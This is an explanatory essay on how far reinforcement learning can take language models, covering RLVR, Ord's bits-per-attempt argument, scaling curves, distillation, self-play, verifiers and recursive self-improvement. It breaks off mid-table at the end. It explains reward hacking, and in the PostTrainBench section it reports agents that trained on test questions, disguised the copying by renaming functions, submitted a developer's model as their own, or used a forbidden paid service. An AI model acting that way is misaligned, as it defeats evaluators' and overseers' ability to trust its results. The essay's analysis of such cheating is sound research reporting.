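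RL could be essential to a proof even if it only made familiar steps more reliable, and search could be essential too. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, even 10,000 independent attempts have less than a one in 100,000 chance of producing the proof. At 95% per step, they have about a 30% chance. At 99%, a single attempt succeeds about 13% of the time. These figures are only a rough illustration, because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes.

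OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of its system with and without RL, so nobody outside the company can tell how much RL contributed. The human contribution is also disputed. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports on the reaction to the Navier–Stokes result. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) describes a claim by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

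The proofs weaken a common inference from Yue and colleagues' findings, because even if a base model limits what RL can achieve, that limit may be very high. Any base model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including a proof of every provable theorem, so the theoretical limit excludes almost nothing. The practical limit depends on which solutions a company can reach with the computing power it can afford. By 2026, these included solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

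### Tasks without a checkable answer

A proof checker can pick out one correct proof from thousands of failed attempts, but no program can pick out a good legal strategy or research topic in the same way. The value of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for general intelligence therefore depends partly on whether its gains carry over to tasks that a program can't check.

The models in Yang's study had trained mainly on mathematics, and where their developers described the training data, physics usually made up no more than about 1% of it. Yet in the 16 models whose base versions had enough tokens, greater reliability raised physics scores by about 3 percentage points on average. Physics requires a model to decide which principles apply before calculating, so something more general than skill at algebra may have improved. But the physics problems had answers that a program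 could check, and they involved much of the same mathematics.

Other evidence suggests that RLVR does not reliably improve a model's written reasoning, which people would need to read when they cannot check the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its written reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed its answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less to the answer after RLVR than before. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

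In tasks that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where the reasoning made little difference, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The model had learned to reach the right answer by a method its explanation did not describe. This is harmless in a puzzle with a known solution, but readers have to judge a business plan or a medical argument partly by its reasoning.

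On tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points, however, the reasoning generally had more effect on the answer and became easier to follow. Yu and colleagues also improved the reasoning by training the model on a small number of good examples before RLVR, or by adding rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and can be understood on its own. Both methods preserved the accuracy gains.

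Developers can extend RL to other tasks by using a trained model as the judge, but then the result depends on the judge's quality. A model rewarded for persuading the judge may learn to be persuasive instead of right. None of these studies tested whether RLVR on mathematics improves judgement in open-ended work. A direct test would show experts pairs of research proposals or legal arguments, one written by a model before RLVR and one by the same model after it, without saying which was which. The experts' preferences could later be compared with how well the proposals or arguments turned out.

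## How much computation reinforcement learning needs for what it teaches

When developers use RL to train a language model on checkable tasks, the model may write thousands of words before receiving a pass or fail grade, whereas pretraining provides a training signal at every word. RL may therefore need far more computation than pretraining to teach the same amount, which would limit how much RL training companies can afford.

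### Bits per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses bits to compare pretraining with reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of up to about 100,000, so seeing the actual token gives it at most about 16 bits. Each token provides less information as the model's predictions improve. Ord estimates that the model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

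A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. If p is the model's success rate, the average information is

bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, each term is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit. At 1%, the terms are about 0.066 and 0.014, which add up to 0.08 bits. The total is lower because the model nearly always fails, so another failure provides very little information. The table assumes attempts of 10,000 tokens.

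| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 880,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a 99% success rate also gives only 0.08 bits. This matters because many practical uses need a model that almost never fails. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the same formula to argue for keeping the success rate near 50% during training.

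Attempts can be much longer than 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and an updated version used about 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens. He concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. By his own figures, the gap could be even larger, since 3 bits per token is 3 million times 1 bit per million tokens.

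### What a few bits can do

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not absorb all the information available to it, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

If RL teaches a model very little information, the model should need very little space to store it. *LoRA Without Regret*, a paper from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this by freezing the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters and training small add-ons instead. The researchers used RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits of information. Training the smallest add-on, which had about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the entire model. When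 the researchers trained models to imitate large sets of written examples, small add-ons ran out of room and learned more slowly.

The same calculation applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained model that learned to reason at length through RL. It made about 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), so each GPU-hour yielded at most 53 bits. Yet this feedback was enough to turn a text predictor into a capable reasoner, and the training used only 3.75% as much computation as pretraining.

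RL probably works despite providing little information per token because the reward bears on exactly the behaviour the developers want. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of what a model learns by predicting text has nothing to do with any particular task. It also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well in practice than RL, even though imitation provides a target at every token, as pretraining does. More information per token is therefore not enough if most of it is irrelevant to the task.

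Ten steps of RL training can involve more than a billion tokens, so the essay makes RL sound more efficient than it is when it says that a model can improve noticeably in as few as ten steps. In the experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each step used 8,192 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens. The single bit of reward also doesn't always reflect whether a solution is correct, since a correct solution can fail because the model forgot to put its answer in a box.

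The shortage of bits also explains why RL needs a good starting point. A few million bits can adjust a model that can already use a language, but they are too few to teach it the language. Developers now often add a stage called mid-training, which trains the model to predict text resembling the task so that it succeeds often enough for RL to begin. Agents that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything through RL, including how to interpret the images on the screen.

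Ord suspects that what RL teaches lacks breadth because RL provides so little information. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari program could apply what it learned in one game to others, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning the next. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two language models, a Qwen and a Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The Qwen model's success rate on an unrelated puzzle rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Training the models to imitate worked solutions, which provides far more information per token, made them forget more of their other skills than RL did. Breadth therefore depends on the content of the information as well as the amount.

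### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

The information argument does not predict how much a model will improve if a company spends ten times as much on RL. To estimate this, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Two of them plot o1's score on AIME problems, one against the computation used for RL and the other against the computation used while answering, called inference compute. The computation increases about 100-fold in each chart.

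With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the gain from RL compute as half the gain from inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, or four tenfold increases instead of two.

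The rounding matters because at exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more compute. A later chart covering both o1 and its successor o3 supports a figure closer to Ord's. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, and at that rate the same gain would take about 7,400 times more. The rule of thumb is reasonable for this one test at one company.

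Ord's next estimate is that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to produce a gain the size of one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He gets there as follows:

1. Each GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before.
2. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference compute.
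3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so three become six.

The second step is the weakest because it applies a rough exchange rate from other systems to reasoning models, and the third step magnifies any error in that rate. A true rate of 300 instead of 1,000 would lower the answer from 1 million to 90,000, and a rate of 3,000 would raise it to 9 million.

Ord links this poor scaling to RL's low information per token, but that doesn't fully explain it. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve would start further to the right but would be no flatter. For the curve to flatten, RL has to become less efficient as it proceeds. That could happen if the model's attempts get longer as it takes on harder problems, because each pass or fail result then takes more computation to produce.

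Ord's simpler and stronger argument is that scaling up RL was cheap at first because companies used so little of it. For example, using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1 might have raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. A further million-fold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord predicted that RL might provide another jump or two beyond GPT-5, but that cheap growth would then end and companies would have to rely on models producing longer, more expensive answers.

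Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. But it considers the evidence thin, because Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI has kept private. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Better algorithms can change the slope a great deal. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO.

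Epoch AI also argues that the cost of achieving a given result falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of any fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The actual decline may be slower, because small models trained to copy larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

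This is a good answer to the worry that companies' costs will stay high, but a weaker one to Ord's claim about the frontier. A task that costs $50,000 this year may cost $5,000 next year, but whoever wants the newest capability still has to pay the initial price.

### Curves that level off

Both of Ord's charts are nearly straight lines, but a test score cannot rise beyond 100%, so the lines must eventually bend. Khatri and colleagues studied where this happens in runs that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Their formula is an S-shaped curve:

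success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the computation used. C_mid is the computation that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The table shows a hypothetical model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours of RL | Success rate |
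|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% |

The first two tenfold increases each add 16.4 points, but the third adds only 3.2. A straight line drawn through the first three results would overestimate the fourth.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on mathematics problems held back from training. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise numbers for one part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to rescale the advantages, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

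A larger pretrained model had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the small model with a sixth of the RL compute the small model used. If the small model's fitted ceiling is right, more RL could not have brought it to the larger model's level. Pretraining a larger model may therefore be a better use of money than a longer RL run, even for a company that cares only about the results of RL.

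Studies from 2026 suggest that developers can predict the results of RL a short way beyond the training they have already observed. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much computation. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning tests.

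Other papers study how to divide a compute budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends trying more problems when training will run for only a few steps, and making more attempts at each problem as the number of steps grows. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size grows predictably with the training budget. These rules make RL less wasteful, but tests of the curves covered only about two- to threefold increases. Ord's estimate for a GPT generation extends a line by a factor of a million, far beyond the range of any published test.

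### Getting more from each attempt

The limit of 1 bit applies only to a single pass-or-fail result. A developer can give partial credit or score each step of a solution. Scoring twenty steps as pass or fail could provide up to 20 bits and would also help locate the mistake. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that using models to judge intermediate steps provides more signal but takes extra computation, which it includes in the training total.

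A learned critic is a value function that estimates, partway through an attempt, how likely the model is to succeed. If the estimate falls from 60% to 10% after one line of a proof, that line probably contains the error. A critic trained only on passes and fails adds no outside information, but it can use what it learned from earlier attempts to judge a new one. Critics are standard in older kinds of RL, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, they have done worse than simple methods like GRPO when training language models.

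Written feedback can contain much more information than a numerical score. For example, an error message may identify the line on which a program failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a method that uses one model as both student and teacher. The model makes an attempt, reads the feedback, and recalculates how likely it would be to choose each token of that attempt. Training shifts the model towards these revised probabilities, so that it behaves more as if it had read the feedback in advance. The method learned from fewer attempts than GRPO, and its advantage grew with model size. With weaker models it could do worse than GRPO, because they were less able to use the feedback.

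Distillation uses a different model as the teacher. A student that only copies the teacher's answers may not learn how to recover from mistakes that the teacher never makes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores every token:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a word a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is about −2.3. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that began this reasoning but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed from them.

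Distillation of this kind can take far less computation than RL. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team, in which RL raised a small model's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL and then used it to teach a copy of the model from before RL. The copy matched the RL-trained model in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

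But the teacher had to learn the behaviour first, and in that experiment it learned through RL. Thinking Machines compares RL to research, where finding a result takes far more work than explaining it afterwards. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, similarly recommend using pass-or-fail rewards on models strong enough to discover better behaviour, and a teacher's detailed scores to pass that behaviour on to smaller models. Spreading a discovery takes much less computation with distillation, but the best model in the world has no stronger teacher to learn from.

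Whether these methods still count as RL depends on the definition. Step-level rewards and critics clearly do, and copying a teacher's finished answers is imitation. The other two are harder to classify, though both use RL algorithms. Thinking Machines trains the student with an ordinary RL algorithm, using the teacher's scores in place of the usual advantages. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains that the self-teaching method can also be read as RL, with a separate advantage for every token. But most of the extra information comes from a teacher's knowledge or from the model's ability to understand an error message, which it acquired mainly through pretraining. If these methods reduce the computation RL needs enough to make it practical, supporters of learning from reward alone can claim only part of the credit.

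### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

Ord's prediction about costs has held up fairly well. Genewein and colleagues reported that the later stages of training now rival pretraining in computation, so companies can no longer increase RL tenfold without noticeably raising the total cost of training. OpenAI's huge search for the Navier–Stokes proof also relied on scaling inference compute, which Ord expected to matter most.

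Progress did not slow, however, as the year's mathematical proofs and the rapid gains on Anthropic's code-speedup test show. Ord's suggestion that companies might be losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence, because RL was near its limit, now looks too pessimistic. He had allowed for another jump or two from RL, so some of the improvement is within his forecast, and better algorithms or larger pretrained models could explain the rest. The companies have not published enough about their training to separate these causes, and his figures remain largely untested.

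## Self-improvement by training on a model's own attempts

In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can keep learning without people producing more training data. Developers can turn this into a loop in which the model attempts a task, a verifier checks the attempt, training makes successful behaviour more likely, and the model moves on to harder tasks. If each round brings new tasks within reach, the model could keep improving for as long as someone pays for the computation. But the loop also needs a supply of suitable tasks and a verifier that stays reliable as the tasks get harder.

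### What Go gave AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the best historical evidence that such a loop can surpass human level without training on human games. It began by playing at random and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network was then trained to predict the move the search had chosen and the eventual winner, which made later searches stronger.

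Go is unusually well suited to this kind of training. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and easily play millions of games. The rules also determine the winner, so a weak player cannot win by impressing a judge. An agent that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent, so it wins about half its games, the success rate at which a pass-or-fail result provides the most information.

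Most useful work lacks at least one of these advantages. A lawyer, for example, cannot replay a trial a million times. *LongZero* (2026) traces current attempts to train language models without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Each attempt needs a substitute for the advantages Go provided.

### Models that write their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python in place of the Go board. One language model both writes problems and solves them, and Python runs the programs to find the right answers. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1. With an input of 3, the output is 7. This gives three kinds of problem:

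1. Predict the output, 7, from the program and the input.
2. Find an input that makes the program produce 7.
3. Write the program, given some of its inputs and outputs and a short description.

A problem of suitable difficulty serves as the evenly matched opponent. The model tries each new problem several times, and the reward for writing it is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem the model solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. A problem it always solves earns 0, and, as an exception to the formula, so does a problem it never solves.

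The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter programming model from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its overall average was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size and type, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems.

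The improvement in mathematics is striking because the model practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues compare its gain of 15.2 points with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on human-selected programming problems. That comparison overstates their method's advantage, since four of the six started from a version that already scored 37.0% in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same model as theirs gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, which is still much less than 15.2.

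"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The model had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and people chose the three kinds of problem, the reward formulas and the rules for rejecting unsafe programs. Models also made much of the gain without learning to write better problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only to solve problems, its average score was 1.4 points lower than when they also trained it to write them. They tested only one answer per question, so the results do not show whether the method made new problems solvable or mainly made the models more reliable.

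Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, one with 7 billion by 10.2 and one with 14 billion by 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the other two kept improving.

In later systems, gains can stop quickly. R-Zero trains one copy of a model to write problems and another to solve them. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero levels off after a few rounds, and *J-Zero* (2026) reports that it peaks in the second round and then declines. The J-Zero system, which also trains a third copy to judge answers, improved in all ten rounds, gaining 9.47 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.23 on tests without them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) attributes such plateaus to a shortage of information the model can still learn. Once that information runs out, further training acts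 like self-distillation, in which a model imitates its own outputs.

### A longer run with a proof checker

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop for much longer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in the proof checker Lean. For each statement the model had not yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related practice problem. A third copy, called the Guide, scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity.

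After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four tries each, but the small model had tried every statement about 1,600 times. The comparison with ordinary RL is more informative. The new method eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that RL never proved in 4 million attempts, although it used 8 million attempts, some of them on practice problems. The new method's long-run ceiling, estimated from a fitted curve, was 7% higher than RL's.

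Without the Guide, the problem-writing copy earned reward for problems that did little to help with the original statements. Over 80% of its problems came to have long conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", and the solver could prove many of them. The fitted ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, a modest difference given that the fits can vary by about 1.1%. Removing the connection to unsolved statements had a larger effect. When the problem-writing copy neither saw those statements nor received the Guide's scores, the method did no better than ordinary RL.

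People still chose the target statements and wrote the Guide's instructions, which they revised after reading many bad problems. The Guide also stayed fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues think it would have to learn too before the method could solve the hardest problems, because the kinds of practice that help will change as the solver improves.

### Searching for better programs

A system can also improve a piece of work without changing the model that produces it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of candidate programs for the same problem. A language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Only correct programs with high scores join the collection (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The system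 also keeps some variety among them so that the search doesn't focus only on variations of one early success.

In AlphaEvolve, an evaluator scores each program, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. The best programs found so far take the place of the equally matched opponent in self-play, because each new program has to compete with them. The programs improve, which gives the language model better ones to work from, but the model's weights stay the same, so it does not get better at suggesting changes. AlphaEvolve is RL only in the broad sense of seeking a high reward by any method.

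AlphaEvolve's results have already contributed to AI development. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found faster code for matrix multiplication, better scheduling for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. The method does not depend on Google's own software, since an open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

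A person has to supply the problem statement, a starting program and the evaluator, and the evaluator can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and finding rewards that led to valid solutions. Gains level off as the programs approach the best score the evaluator allows. After that, someone has to choose a new problem or a better measure of success.

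### Discovering the learning rule itself

DiscoRL, another Google DeepMind project, improves the rule that RL agents learn by. People normally design these rules, such as the TD error, and *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes them as the product of years of manual research. In DiscoRL, many agents learn in many environments using a shared rule, and an outer learning process adjusts the rule so that agents using it earn more reward.

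*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes a learning rule, itself found by machine, that beat all existing ones on the standard set of Atari games. The rule gets agents to predict things that nobody had specified, such as when large rewards are coming and how uncertain their own future choices will be. The 2026 *Paper Notes* on the study give its score, averaged over the middle half of results, as 13.86 on the usual scale, where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked on games that were not used to discover it, including NetHack. A version that learned from a wider range of environments was stronger still, so the method had not clearly reached a limit.

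DiscoRL comes closer to recursive self-improvement than AlphaZero because it improves how agents learn as well as how they play. But people still designed the outer process that searches for the learning rule, and they chose the environments and rewards. Like Go, video games also provide exact scores and take little compute to simulate. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of RL algorithms. Their result supports this for games but does not show that a rule found in games would be best for training language models.

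### Why the verifier sets the limit

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard problem, and 1% of them are correct. A checker passes every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones, so 100 correct attempts and 198 wrong ones are rewarded. About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong, even though the checker classifies 98% of attempts correctly. The table shows how the same checker performs on easier and harder problems.

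| Attempts that are correct | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

A self-improvement loop keeps moving to harder problems, which makes correct attempts rarer. A checker that works well at the start can therefore become inadequate even if its error rate stays the same.

The damage depends on why the wrong attempts pass. If they pass by accident, a correct method earns a reward every time while any particular mistake earns one only 2% of the time, so training still favours the correct method. But if all 198 come from one trick that always works, such as a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer, the trick earns a reward as reliably as the correct method and is twice as common. Training could easily settle on the trick. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

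*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) cites evidence that training can tolerate a fair amount of accidental error. In one study, training still produced most of the usual improvement when up to 15% of the verifier's labels were wrong. But that study used a fixed set of problems. When a model writes its own, bad problems can lead it to write more bad problems.

Pu and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A filter let through only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The model's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Accuracy reached 67% even when the reward measured only how well the model's answers agreed with one another. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

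Comparing answers with the program's real output did not prevent the collapse. Some programs give different results each time they run, so they have no stable right answer. When rewarded for agreement, the model learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. A verifier therefore has to check both that the question makes sense and that the answer is correct.

The collapse could also be hard to predict from test scores. When the filter let through 5% of invalid programs, the model's agreement with itself began to diverge from its real accuracy in training, but its test score barely changed. The score was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of invalid programs, but fell to 0.4% when it let through 40%. Even with a perfect filter, progress eventually stopped because fewer than 1% of the model's new problems were both valid and suitably difficult. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally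 adding outside problems.

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run a program, trained models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. They think self-improvement has generally been stronger with more reliable verifiers, though they describe this as a pattern in the papers they read and not a measured law. In one experiment they cite, models criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, but the work began to progress again after a single outside check in the third round.

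*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in Der Spiegel, quotes Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his dissertation on self-improving AI, as calling verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Yang adds that people still decide which part of an AI system to improve. Jeff Clune, who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, is more optimistic and says solutions to all the obstacles exist but need refinement. The results with proof checkers support Clune's view, but only for problems whose answers can be checked.

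### Four things a system can improve

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted most of them by what the system improves:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and other behaviour during use | A model criticises and rewrites its draft | 393 |
| The policy, through training | Absolute Zero | 340 |
| The evaluator | A model learns to judge answers better | 318 |
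| The research process | AlphaEvolve | 139 |

The other 60 papers are about theory, limits and safety. The counts are only a rough guide to the field because they depend partly on the search terms and a single person checked the automatic sorting. But the categories are useful because they separate improvements by how long they last and what they affect. A better draft helps with one task, while a better policy helps with every later task of the same kind. A better evaluator can improve any system that trains against it, and a better research process can improve the next generation of systems.

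Ordinary RL training belongs in the second category. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its policy, but not the method by which the model learns. After 200 rounds with GRPO, a model may be much better at mathematics and able to earn more useful rewards, but in round 201 it still learns from them by the same formula, at a learning rate that people chose. RL therefore becomes part of a recursive process only if someone, or the system itself, uses the improved model to improve the training of the next one.

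Researchers often use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) identified 114 studies that had built and tested a self-improvement loop, and 90 of them used the term for it. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work in their larger collection improves a system against a fixed outside standard, usually with people auditing the results.

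### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do part of this research themselves. Each agent was given a small pretrained model to improve on one benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on one powerful GPU. The agent had to find or create training data, choose a method and write the code. The test used four models and seven benchmarks, on subjects including mathematics, programming and health advice.

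The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own tuned versions of these models scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to follow the test's format, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when they were first shown a few worked examples. Progress was fast, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier, scored only 9.9%.

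Agents sometimes train a model to do better on a narrow task than the developer's own version. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's version scored 67%. The agent had an easier goal, because Google had tuned its version for many uses, but it also had far less computing power.

The agents all relied mainly on training the model to imitate good examples, and rarely used RL. Only the Claude agents tried GRPO, an RL method, and always after a first stage of imitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. The preference for imitation may reflect the short time limit, since imitation is simpler and usually gives quick gains. The results also show that AI could automate some of its own development without using much RL.

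Some agents got high scores by breaking the rules. An AI judge inspected the agents' code and flagged 23 cases, across five agents, of training on test questions or close copies of them. One agent repeated all 448 questions of a science test ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. In one case, it renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train its model and submitted the developer's tuned version instead. Another agent acknowledged that it was not allowed to use a paid AI service to create data, then did so about four and a half hours later, when the instruction was probably no longer in its working memory.

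Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, so the cheating they detected did not raise the results. They suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for this is mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and no violations. But the cases show that a loop in which agents train models would need protection against cheating by both the agents and the models.

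These results are from March 2026, and developers have since released much stronger agents. *TrainExplorer* (2026) runs the same test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues describe a larger demonstration, A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI system managed several weeks of training for a 30-billion-parameter model with no person involved, proposing changes, starting the training runs and deciding which results to keep. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

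During that work, the system's internal test scores kept reaching new records while the external score did not move, so the system began treating a high internal score as a warning sign. This is a promising response to an unreliable verifier, but it depended on an external score for comparison, and people had chosen the overall objective.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes further towards recursion. RSI-Dojo generates many tasks in which an agent has to train a model, and records the agent's work so that developers can use it to train the agent's own model. A model could then get better at training models through practice, a step that ordinary RL leaves out. Other projects have instead raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents better tools and more structured instructions.

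## What the answer implies for the speed and route of recursive self-improvement

AI agents can already train small models and manage weeks of a larger model's training, although people still choose the goals. How quickly this could become recursive self-improvement depends partly on whether RL is a sufficient basis for intelligence. Four answers lead to different forecasts:

| Answer about RL | What would limit progress | Expected course |
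|---|---|---|
| RL on pretrained models is enough | Computing power, suitable tasks and reliable verifiers | Companies automate their own research and progress speeds up |
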